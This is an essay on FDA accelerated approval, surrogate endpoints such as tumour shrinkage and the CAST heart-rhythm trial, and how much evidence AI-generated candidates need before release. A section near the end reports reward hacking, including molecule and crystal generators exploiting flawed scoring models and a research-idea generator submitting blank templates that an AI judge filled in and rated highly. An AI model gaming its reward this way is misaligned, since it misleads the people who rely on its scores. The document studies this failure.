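# What accelerated drug approval teaches about loosening oversight of AI-generated discoveries

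## Accelerated approval and the question AI raises about it

Accelerated approval allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let a drug onto the market before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The drug must treat a serious condition and change some early measure, such as the size of a tumour, in a way that the agency judges reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The maker must then run a further study to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA introduced the procedure in 1992. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) counts 278 such approvals up to 2021, a small share of the agency's approvals in that time.

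AI systems can produce *candidates*, meaning proposed drugs, materials or policies that nobody has yet shown to work, much faster than anyone can test them. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug design to a Ferrari in a queue for a single slow toll booth, because finding out whether a drug works in the human body takes as long as ever. This raises the question of whether some candidates should go into use on weaker evidence and be checked later. Some people already call for faster approval of AI-designed drugs. Regulators have used a version of this approach, accelerated approval, for more than thirty years, so its record is relevant to AI-generated candidates outside medicine too.

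A surge of AI-discovered drugs is still mostly a forecast. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) makes that point in its title, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) showed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026.

### The ordinary route, and why AIDS patients could not wait for it

A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 takes several months and looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years and gives the first signs of whether the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that start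 trials get through all three phases. Most drugs that do well enough in phase 2 to continue never get past phase 3, which matters because accelerated approval often rests on roughly phase 2 evidence.

Phase 3 trials are usually randomised, meaning chance decides whether a patient gets the new drug or the comparison treatment. The two groups are therefore similar on average in age, severity of illness and even things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in how they fare comes either from the drug or from luck.

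In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which require drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a drug works. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean two successful trials, to guard against false positives, according to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*. At the customary statistical threshold, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of appearing to work in a single trial, and about one in 1,600 in two independent trials.

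That standard has since loosened. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as leaders of the agency, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would now normally be enough. BioPharma Dive linked the change to the accelerated approval model and noted that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had already reached the market on the basis of one main trial. A drug that completes the ordinary route gets *regular approval* (the FDA also calls it "traditional"), and its maker has no remaining duty to prove its benefit.

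Many people with AIDS in the 1980s could expect to die before a trial programme of that length finished. BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's association, recounts that patients and advocacy groups demanded that the FDA reconsider its process for incurable, fatal diseases. The agency first responded with an interim rule for "desperately ill patients", *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (FDA, 1988). Under this rule, the agency and a drug's maker would meet after phase 1 to design phase 2 studies strong enough to support approval on their own. The FDA expected this to cut clinical testing time by a third or a half, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA accelerated approval reg requires replication of Phase II findings* (1988).

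The agency then went further and approved two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Zalcitabine's approval took eight months, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA's 26 new molecular entity approvals in 1992*.

In December 1992, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) made this practice a general rule. Some commenters on the draft asked why the agency needed a rule when it had just approved two drugs without one. The FDA replied that those two were a special case because a federal institute was already running the studies of clinical benefit, which were nearly complete, and the makers had agreed in advance to quick removal if the drugs failed. The rule would secure the same guarantees for drugs that lacked these arrangements.

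A sharper objection came from Leber, the FDA's director of neuropharmacology. He wrote that the plan would "rely on the speculations of experts" about unvalidated measures, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA accelerated approval reg is inconsistent with FD&C Act*. He thought this hard to reconcile with the 1962 standard. One public commenter on the draft likewise complained that belief would replace evidence.

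The FDA argued that the law requires good evidence that a drug has the effect its label describes, and that here the label would describe an effect on the early measure. This answers the legal objection better than the scientific one. A trial may show beyond doubt that a drug raises CD4 counts, but inferring from this that patients will live longer still requires judgement, as the agency conceded.

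### One cancer drug, from first trial to final verdict

The example here is an imaginary drug for people with advanced lung cancer whose tumours have kept growing despite the standard treatments. The steps it would go through come from the FDA's draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024). According to Anbil (2026), in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, the FDA had still not finalised this guidance in May 2026.

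The company begins with a *single-arm trial*, in which every patient gets the drug and there is no comparison group. It enrols 100 patients, and in 35 of them the tumours shrink by an agreed amount and stay that way for some months. Tumours like these rarely shrink without treatment, so the company can credit the drug. It cannot tell whether the drug improved *overall survival*, the time from the start of a trial to death from any cause, because nobody knows how long these patients would have lived without it. A single-arm trial has the same limitation for *progression-free survival*, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies.

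Tumour shrinkage is a *surrogate endpoint*: a measure used in place of how patients feel, function or survive. A *clinical endpoint* measures one of those things directly. Overall survival is a clinical endpoint. Progression-free survival looks like one, but the FDA treats it as a surrogate, since a scan can show growth that the patient does not yet feel. (The pathway also accepts some early clinical endpoints, for instance a short-term improvement in a chronic disease where only a lasting one would matter much.)

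The FDA's reviewers decide that a 35% response rate is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life, and they grant accelerated approval for one *indication*, or approved use, which here is this cancer at this stage after those earlier treatments. A drug may have several indications, each with its own status. The company can now sell the drug, but the label must state that the clinical benefit is uncertain. The company must also submit its advertising to the FDA before using it and report on its follow-up study about every 180 days. By the date of approval, the FDA must set conditions for that study, such as a completion date, and a 2022 reform law lets it require that the study already be under way.

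The maker must run a follow-up study, the *confirmatory trial*, to verify the benefit that the approval assumed. In this case, the company randomises 600 patients between its drug and standard chemotherapy and compares how long they live. Recruitment can be difficult because patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. Schultz, a lawyer who spoke at a National Academies workshop, said that some patients cannot wait for full proof, but that a drug sold too early may never get a proper trial, which would harm future patients.

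Cancer drug companies often avoid the problem by running the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the same disease. A positive result is good news, but these patients differ somewhat from those for whom the FDA approved the drug. A company can also use one randomised trial for both accelerated approval and confirmation, measuring tumour response early and survival later, provided it keeps the interim survival results confidential.

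If the drug group lives longer, the FDA accepts that the company has verified the benefit and releases it from the requirement. This change from accelerated to regular approval is *conversion*. The other ending is *withdrawal*, the removal of an approved use by the maker or by the FDA. The agency may use a fast procedure for this if

- the maker does not pursue the confirmatory trial diligently;
- the trial fails to verify the benefit;
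- other evidence shows that nobody has established the drug as safe or effective in its approved use; or
- the maker's advertising is false or misleading.

Even the fast procedure for withdrawing approval includes written notice, a chance to appeal, a meeting with the commissioner or a stand-in, and a period for public comment. After a failed trial, the agency "may" withdraw approval but is not required to.

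### Known to predict, or only reasonably likely to

Approval on a surrogate endpoint is fairly common. A *validated* surrogate endpoint, one known to predict benefit, can support regular approval. Blood pressure is an example. Trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, so doctors and the FDA do not wait for strokes to learn whether a blood-pressure pill works.

The FDA reserves accelerated approval for surrogate measures that have not been validated but are reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. Its examples include the disappearance of tuberculosis bacteria from a patient's sputum as a sign that the infection will clear. A reduced fever does not qualify, because it doesn't show whether the drug affected the infection causing it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues stress that correlation alone is not enough to validate a surrogate. The surrogate has to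 predict how the clinical outcome changes when a treatment changes the surrogate.

A measure can come to count as stronger evidence over time. For HIV, the FDA once gave accelerated approval based on 24 weeks of suppressed virus in the blood and accepted 48 weeks of suppression as confirmation. It now regards the amount of virus in the blood as a validated measure, so short-term suppression supports regular approval.

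Cancer measures are harder to classify. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the removal of amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease only under accelerated approval, and blood pressure only under traditional approval. For many solid tumours, it lists both tumour response and progression-free survival under either heading, depending on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, the remaining uncertainty and the other treatments available. A measure that leaves one cancer drug's benefit in doubt can therefore be accepted as proof of benefit for another.

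### Programmes with similar names

The FDA has several programmes whose names suggest speed, and it acknowledges that this causes confusion. Under priority review, the agency aims to decide on an application within six months, which is faster than usual. Breakthrough therapy designation speeds the development and review of drugs that may be a substantial improvement on existing ones. Fast track similarly speeds drugs that address an unmet need. None of these three programmes changes what a maker has to prove, and one drug can have all three as well as accelerated approval.

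A drug with accelerated approval is an approved drug. Emergency use authorisation, which the first Covid-19 vaccines received, is a separate legal power that temporarily lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency, on a lower standard of evidence.

### What giving up validation would mean

Critics of the pathway say that it traded validation for speed, which could mean several things. The simplest is that nobody ever verifies the drug's benefit, because the confirmatory trial never happens or ends without a usable answer, and the drug stays on sale anyway. A drug withdrawn after a failed trial is not an example of this, because the trial tested for a benefit and found none. Patients took a drug that did not help them in the meantime, but that is an openly accepted risk of the pathway.

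Verification can also come late. The pathway allows some delay by design, so a fair assessment considers whether the trial met the completion date agreed between the FDA and the maker, and how many patients were treated while the drug's benefit was unverified. A drug whose trial is still on schedule is not evidence for or against the pathway.

The least visible loss occurs when a maker verifies the benefit only on another surrogate endpoint. A drug can win accelerated approval on tumour response, then conversion on progression-free survival, without anyone knowing whether patients live longer or feel better. This is common. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* reports that 29 of 48 conversions relied on surrogate measures. How much is lost depends on how well the second measure predicts clinical benefit. The HIV drugs also won conversion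 on a surrogate, viral load, which proved reliable. For a cancer in which progression-free survival poorly predicts length of life, conversion changes the drug's legal status but doesn't establish whether patients benefit.

### Where the comparison with AI may fail

Accelerated approval relaxes the last stage of testing and keeps the earlier ones. The drug's maker still needs adequate and well-controlled trials, and the FDA does not accept evidence of pharmacological activity alone. A model's prediction that a molecule will bind to its target is much less direct evidence of benefit to patients than a shrunken tumour is, so a good record for accelerated approval would not justify releasing drug candidates based on such predictions.

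The pathway also covers serious illnesses with few alternatives. A patient who has run out of treatments may reasonably take a drug that might not work. Few people need a new cement or a new rule for school admissions that urgently. The existing versions work tolerably well, and the people harmed if a new one fails may never have agreed to the risk.

Under accelerated approval, one named company earns money from the drug and owes the FDA a trial to check whether it works. But an AI-generated material in an open database may have no owner, and fifty cities may copy a policy without any of them being responsible for finding out whether it worked.

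Finally, the FDA can withdraw its approval, and pharmacies can stop dispensing a drug within weeks. Many other things are harder to recall. People who have come to depend on a policy may block its repeal, and faulty cement is hard to remove from a finished bridge.

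## When an early measure predicts real benefit and when it misleads

Accelerated approval depends on surrogate endpoints predicting real benefit, and statisticians have studied since the 1980s when they do. They found that a surrogate can predict very well which patients will die and still mislead researchers about which drug helps patients live longer.

### Why correlation is not enough

Over the next year, more people will die in a group of a thousand with grey hair than in a group of a thousand without it, but dyeing their hair would not prevent any of those deaths. Ellenberg and Hamilton, writing about cancer trials in the 1980s, described a surrogate as a convenient measure "sufficiently well correlated" with the outcome of interest. Grey hair could meet that requirement, but they also wanted a biological rationale.

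Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measure is a surrogate for survival only if a test of whether the drug changes the measure is also a valid test of whether the drug changes survival. To make this checkable, he turned it into conditions on the death rate. Let λ(t) be the death rate at time t, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x the treatment a patient received. The main condition is

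λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

For a surrogate measure to stand in for survival, the drug's whole effect on survival has to pass through it. Once a doctor knows a patient's history on that measure, learning which treatment the patient took should add nothing to the forecast. Hair dye fails this test because a person with dyed brown hair has a higher risk of death than a person whose hair is naturally brown.

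The surrogate must also help predict the death rate, so λ(t | S(t)) must differ from λ(t). Finally, the drug's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk, which rules out the unusual case where changes in different patients cancel out exactly.

Prentice applied the main condition to tumour response. Among patients whose tumours disappear, the death rate must be the same whichever drug they took, and the same must hold among patients whose tumours remain. A drug breaks this condition if it has life-threatening side effects or if it partly shrinks tumours in patients counted as non-responders. Prentice called the criterion "stringent" and thought tumour response worth measuring even when it doesn't meet it.

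On this definition, no measure is a surrogate for every comparison of treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to do so when comparing cholesterol drugs, which prevent heart disease in a different way. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that researchers must validate progression-free survival separately for each cancer indication and each intervention.

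The criteria are hard to use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024), a guide for people who write trial protocols, calls them conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that the main condition requires the drug to have no effect at all on deaths except through the surrogate. To check this, researchers need a large trial that counts deaths, which is the trial they hoped to avoid. Even if they detect no other effect in that trial, there may still be one.

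### How a drug can improve the measure and kill patients

In 1996, the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets described how a surrogate can fail. It may have no part in causing the outcome, as grey hair accompanies ageing but doesn't cause death. The disease may kill by several paths while the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate, so the benefit is smaller than the surrogate predicts. The drug may also help by a path that bypasses the surrogate, and researchers who rely on the surrogate could then reject a useful drug. Or the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease, such as heart damage.

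The last of these can reverse the result. In the invented example below, a bad reading on a blood test raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 20%. The drug turns many bad readings into good ones, but it is toxic and adds ten percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it.

| | Bad reading | Good reading | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients without the drug | 120 of 600 die (20%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) | 160 |
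| 1,000 patients on the drug | 60 of 200 die (30%) | 160 of 800 die (20%) | 220 |

The drug prevents 40 deaths by improving 400 readings, but its toxicity causes 100, a net increase of 60. In both groups, patients with good readings die less often than patients with bad ones, so the test still predicts death, as doctors believed. A single-arm trial would look encouraging because 80% of patients would have good readings, and those who responded would outlive those who did not. Without a comparison group, the trial would not show the 60 extra deaths.

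*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the *surrogate paradox* as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate (the early measure) and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can still be useful for comparing drugs that are toxic. If several drugs all added the same ten points of risk, the one that improved the most readings would still be the best. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out a worse case, in which the risk of lethal toxicity rises in step with the benefit that comes through the surrogate. A bigger improvement in the measure may then bring no gain in survival.

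### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable that this would save lives. Beta-blockers, which affect heart rhythm among other things, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, but nobody knew whether the effect on rhythm was the reason.

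The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of four drugs in 1982. The study, in 500 patients, showed that doctors could suppress the extra beats with acceptable safety, but it was too small to measure the drugs' effect on deaths. The full trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested three of the four drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's summary, patients had few or no symptoms and needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. They also needed a weakened heart, measured by the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. It could be no higher than 55% for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% for later ones.

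Before randomisation, every patient went through an open trial period in which doctors looked for a drug and dose that worked. Patients could continue only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their runs of consecutive extra beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 had their arrhythmia suppressed and were randomised to an active drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded on the surrogate, which made the trial about as favourable a test of the surrogate as possible.

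The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months. In the *Preliminary report*, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo (relative risk 2.5, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group.

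The final count was slightly higher. Journal Watch (1991) gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or 8.3% against 3.5%. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. Arrhythmia accounted for 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart causes accounted for 17 and 5, mostly new heart attacks with shock or worsening heart failure, so the harm was not limited to arrhythmia. The investigators could not explain the mechanism.

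Moricizine did no better. The investigators continued testing it in a second phase, with sicker patients and a higher maximum dose. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they ended this phase early too, because too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug. During that time, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

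In a later analysis of both phases, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about two-thirds the risk of arrhythmic death of those whose extra beats were hard to suppress, after adjustment for age, heart function and other differences. Comparing these two groups without a placebo group could therefore have made the drugs appear to save lives.

CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since applied the trial's findings too widely, to kinds of heart disease it did not study. Prentice's warning about carrying a surrogate from one treatment or group of patients to another also applies to evidence of harm.

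### Comparing drug effects across many trials

A single trial rarely settles whether a surrogate is valid, so researchers compare many. For each trial they calculate two *hazard ratios*, one for death and one for the surrogate, progression-free survival. A hazard ratio of 0.7 for death means that, at any given moment, patients on the new treatment die at 70% of the rate of patients in the comparison group. Researchers then plot each trial as a dot on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along the bottom and its effect on survival up the side.

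If the dots lie close to a sloping line, an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on survival. *Trial-level R²* measures how close they lie. At 1, the effect on the surrogate accounts for all the variation in survival effects between trials, and at 0 it accounts for none. This differs from patient-level correlation, which measures only whether patients who do well on the surrogate live longer, as people with less grey hair or fewer extra heartbeats tend to.

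*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes the cut-offs that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses for the correlation r, the square root of R². The institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for r is at or above 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70 (an R² of 0.49), and uncertain otherwise.

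It is often uncertain whether an early measure predicts survival, as in a recent breast cancer analysis, *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026). PFS2 is the time until a patient's cancer progresses for a second time, after the next treatment, or the patient dies. Across 15 randomised trials, R² was 0.51, and the interval for r ran from 0.20 to 0.89. The slope was 0.53, so on the graph's logarithmic scale each step of improvement in PFS2 went with about half a step in survival. When the researchers used survival results from longer follow-up, available for nine trials, R² fell to 0.31 and the interval for r included zero.

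Researchers can also calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict any gain in survival. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) did this for treatments aimed directly at a small number of secondary tumours. In 18 trials, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.80, and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79. A treatment therefore had to cut the rate of progression or death by more than a fifth before researchers could predict longer survival. In the nine trials that allowed up to five tumours, the threshold was 0.58, which requires a cut of more than 42%, though nine trials is a small sample. Similarly, people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed about accelerated approval saw a big effect on the surrogate as a good sign for conversion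 and a small one as a bad sign.

In the wider cancer literature, early measures are mostly weak or modest predictors of overall survival. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies across 20 types of cancer. It found that response rate predicted overall survival more weakly and less consistently than it predicted progression-free survival, and that the strength of the link followed no clear pattern by cancer type. Progression-free survival is not a much better predictor. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes its trial-level link with overall survival as usually weak or moderate. A review in the *European Journal of Cancer*, quoted in Links Medicus' *Association Between Surrogate End-points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2019), found "low or modest correlation" with survival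 for most cancer surrogates.

Often nobody has checked whether a surrogate measure predicts survival. Researchers who examined 30 regular approvals of cancer drugs based on surrogates found a trial-level analysis for only 15 of them, and only three of those 15 reported a high correlation with survival. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* looked at 73 indications without a documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, its search found no published study of how well the surrogate predicted survival. For the other 38, the correlation was high for 10, moderate for 7 and low for 21. In six of the ten with a high correlation, trials had documented a lack of survival benefit, so a drug approved on a surrogate that correlates highly with survival may still not extend it. The 73 indications can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers had excluded every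 indication with a documented benefit.

A low R² can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. Patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the survival gap even if the drug works. Trials with few deaths estimate survival effects imprecisely, and that noise lowers R². If all the trials tested similar drugs with similar effects, there is little variation for the surrogate to explain. These studies therefore show that regulators who rely on tumour response and progression-free survival usually have weak grounds for predicting whether patients will live longer, or by how much, but not that these measures are worthless.

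### Why viral load worked

HIV viral load, which the FDA now treats as a validated measure, is an example of a good surrogate. The virus causes the disease, antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, and the test measures how much of it is in the blood. Most of the drugs' benefit to patients therefore comes from reducing what the test measures, as Prentice's main condition requires. Doctors still have to check separately for side effects such as liver damage, which a viral load test cannot detect.

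For most solid tumours, the early measure is less directly linked to survival. A cancer can shrink and then return in a resistant form, and the drug that shrank it can do serious damage elsewhere in the body.

LDL cholesterol is another measure that the FDA accepts as validated, in this case for predicting heart attacks and strokes.

### Picking the best of ten thousand

An early measure can also mislead when it is used to choose among many candidates rather than to judge one drug, because picking the best score favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake.

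A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose each candidate has a true value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a test scores it as that value plus an independent error from the same bell curve. Scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, the best of 10 draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. Multiplying by 1.41 gives expected best scores of 2.2 and 5.4.

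True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The best of 10 has an expected true value of 1.1, and the best of 10,000 has one of 2.7. Someone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed by 1.1 points in the small search and by 2.7 in the large one. But the large search still found a much better candidate. In this model more searching always helps, and the cure for the disappointment is to halve the score. (The squared correlation between score and true value is 0.5 here, about the same as for PFS2 in the breast cancer trials.)

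This favorable result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose now that one candidate in 1,000 has a peculiarity that the test misreads, adding between 10 and 100 points that are unrelated to the candidate's true value. The errors are now *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

| Candidates scored | Best score, bell-curve errors | True value of that candidate | True value of the winner if 1 in 1,000 is misread |
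|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

With 100 candidates, usually none is misread, and selection works almost as well as before. With 10,000, about ten are misread, and the winner is nearly always the one with the largest misreading. Its true value is close to the average of all the candidates, so choosing it is little better than picking at random. Halving the score no longer helps, because a score of 90 contains almost no information about the true value.

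Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem. Researchers who checked the test against the truth on 200 candidates would have an 82% chance of seeing no misread candidates, and they would report a good correlation. The flaw matters only in a search much larger than the validation study.

### When a generator finds the flaw

In the model, misread candidates turn up by chance, but a generator trained against the test can find them much faster. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces candidates, a scoring model grades them, and training adjusts the generator to produce more of whatever earned high grades. If a flaw in the scorer gives some candidates the highest grades, training makes the generator produce more of them, however rare they were at the start. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its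 value once people use it as a target.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces part of the problem to image generators that keep changing while the model that scores them stays fixed. A generator can make as many attempts as training allows, and nobody repairs the scoring model between attempts.

In drug design, the score is often a docking score, which predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to its target protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) describes how a generator can raise this score by attaching long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places. The resulting molecules are harder to make and pass less easily into cells. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), the score's errors are serious but relatively contained when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, and the risk grows when the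 generator is set to optimize the score.

Scoring models are least reliable on molecules unlike those they learned from, which *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) identifies as the cause of reward hacking. One possible remedy is to reward the generator for staying within the range where the scorer is reliable. *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design* (2025) tried this with several scoring models at once. More than 40% of the generated molecules fell within the reliable range of all the models, but in some scenarios that share did not rise during training. The researchers suspected this was because their yes-or-no reward gave molecules no credit for getting closer to the range.

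*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) trained a generator to propose stable crystals and found that it exploited flaws in its reward. A model estimated each crystal's energy, and the reward rose without limit as that energy fell relative to the most stable known combinations of the same elements. The generator converged on a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds that the model wrongly rated as extraordinarily stable, partly because it had few competing compounds for comparison. The researchers stopped giving rewards where such comparisons were sparse, and they also had to block a separate exploit involving crystals made of a single element.

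The repaired system did improve results. Even with a simpler reward without a creativity term, the share of proposals that were new, distinct and at least nearly stable rose from 13.4% to 39.3%. The researchers warn that some of this improvement may be circular, because their benchmark shares components with the reward, including an energy model and reference data. Only one of their checks, a quantum-mechanical calculation, was not used in any reward.

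*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a cruder failure in a system that generates research ideas. A second AI model judged each idea by comparing it with the abstract of a real paper. The generator began to submit a template with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which had the abstract, filled in the missing idea and gave it full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training and then climbed to nearly 1.0 by the eleventh, though the ideas had not improved. The researchers discovered this by reading the top-scoring outputs.

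Tumour shrinkage in a patient is less likely to mislead than a high score from a model, since the drug has to work in a living body. But designing drugs to do well on a surrogate still changes which drugs reach the trial, so evidence that the surrogate worked for older drugs may not apply to the new ones. CAST involved a little selection of this kind. The investigators chose three drugs out of four after a pilot study that could measure suppression of extra heartbeats but not deaths, and all three turned out to be harmful. A generator that designed thousands of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats would have many more chances to produce one that did so in a dangerous way.

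## How much proof to require when candidates arrive faster than tests

A regulator deciding on a new drug can make two mistakes. It can approve a drug that fails (a type I error) or hold back one that works (a type II error). The first usually gets more attention, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that this makes the FDA too cautious. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but the people who die waiting for a good one, the "invisible graveyard", are harder to identify.

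That may explain why regulators lean one way, but it doesn't show which mistake is worse for a particular drug. Comparing the two requires measuring the harm from each in the same units.

### A rule for releasing early

Suppose a drug has passed an early test, and the regulator must either allow sales now or wait for the confirmatory trial. Let p be the chance that the drug works. If it works, patients gain a benefit B each year, and early release gives them that benefit for Tc extra years, the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for the trial. If it doesn't work, it does harm H each year, through side effects and through better treatments that patients pass up. The harm lasts Tw years, until somebody removes the drug. Waiting avoids the harm and gives up the benefit, so early release is better on average when

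p·B·Tc > (1 − p)·H·Tw

Solving for p gives the lowest acceptable chance of success:

p > H·Tw / (B·Tc + H·Tw)

Cancer drugs with accelerated approval have typically taken about 3.1 years to convert to regular approval, or 3.8 years to be withdrawn. If the yearly harm from a failed drug is a quarter of the yearly benefit from a working one, a drug's chance of working must exceed 0.95/4.05, or about 0.23, for early release to be worthwhile. If failed drugs stay on sale for ten years, that threshold rises to 2.5/5.6, or about 0.45. A drug with a one-in-three chance of working is therefore worth releasing early if failed drugs are withdrawn after 3.8 years, but not if they stay on sale for ten.

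The bar rises when failed drugs stay on sale after the confirmatory trial ends, or when nobody runs the trial. A slow trial alone does not raise it, because the delay extends both the time failed drugs are on sale and the time patients would have waited for working drugs without accelerated approval. If failed drugs left the market on the day the trial ended, Tw would equal Tc, and p would have to exceed only H/(B + H), which is 0.20 here, however long the trial took.

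### Price, trials and trust

The rule leaves out the drug's price, which reduces the net benefit of a working drug and adds to the loss from a failed one. If a year's supply costs a quarter of what B is worth, the required p with the cancer timings rises from 0.23 to 0.45, the same increase that leaving failed drugs on sale for ten years would cause.

It also leaves out how early release harms trials. Early sales slow recruitment, so the 3.1 years probably overstates how long patients would have waited if the drug had not been on sale. If the trial would otherwise have taken 2.1 years, the bar is 0.31. Also, once doctors adopt a useless drug as the usual treatment, the next company may have to test its own drug against it, and beating a useless drug proves little.

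Lost trust is harder to measure. Doctors who have seen several drugs fail after early approval may hesitate to prescribe one that works. All drug makers share the harm, so no single maker has much reason to prevent it.

### Base rates and the testing queue

The value of p in the rule depends on both the accuracy of the early test and the *base rate*, the share of untested candidates that work.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and that an early test passes 80% of the ones that work and 20% of the ones that don't. It passes 80 candidates that work and 180 that don't. Although the test classifies 80% of each group correctly, only 31% of the candidates it passes work. That is above the 23% bar but below the 45% bar.

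Now suppose AI produces ten times as many candidates of the same quality. Of these, 2,600 pass the early test. If there is room for 100 confirmatory trials a year, clearing the queue takes 26 years, and the average candidate waits 13 years for its trial to begin.

The queue would delay trials of working candidates too, so it doesn't necessarily change how much proof to require, but it does raise the stakes. With 1,000 candidates, the 180 bad ones wait 1.3 years on average, for a total of 234 years of failed products in use before their trials start. With 10,000 candidates, the total is 23,400 years. Ten times the candidates produce a hundred times the exposure, to good products and bad ones alike. The benefits still outweigh the harms if H is a quarter of B, but if H turns out to be half of B, the net harm is a hundred times what it would have been in the smaller programme.

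AI could also change the base rate:

| Share of candidates that work | Good releases per 1,000 | Bad releases per 1,000 | Share of releases that are sound | Queue for 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 21 years |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 26 years |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 38 years |

If AI raises the share of candidates that work to 30%, most of those released early will work, and early release looks good even if the failures are removed slowly. But the queue gets longer because more candidates pass the early test. If AI instead adds many weak candidates, the same test becomes nearly worthless as a basis for release.

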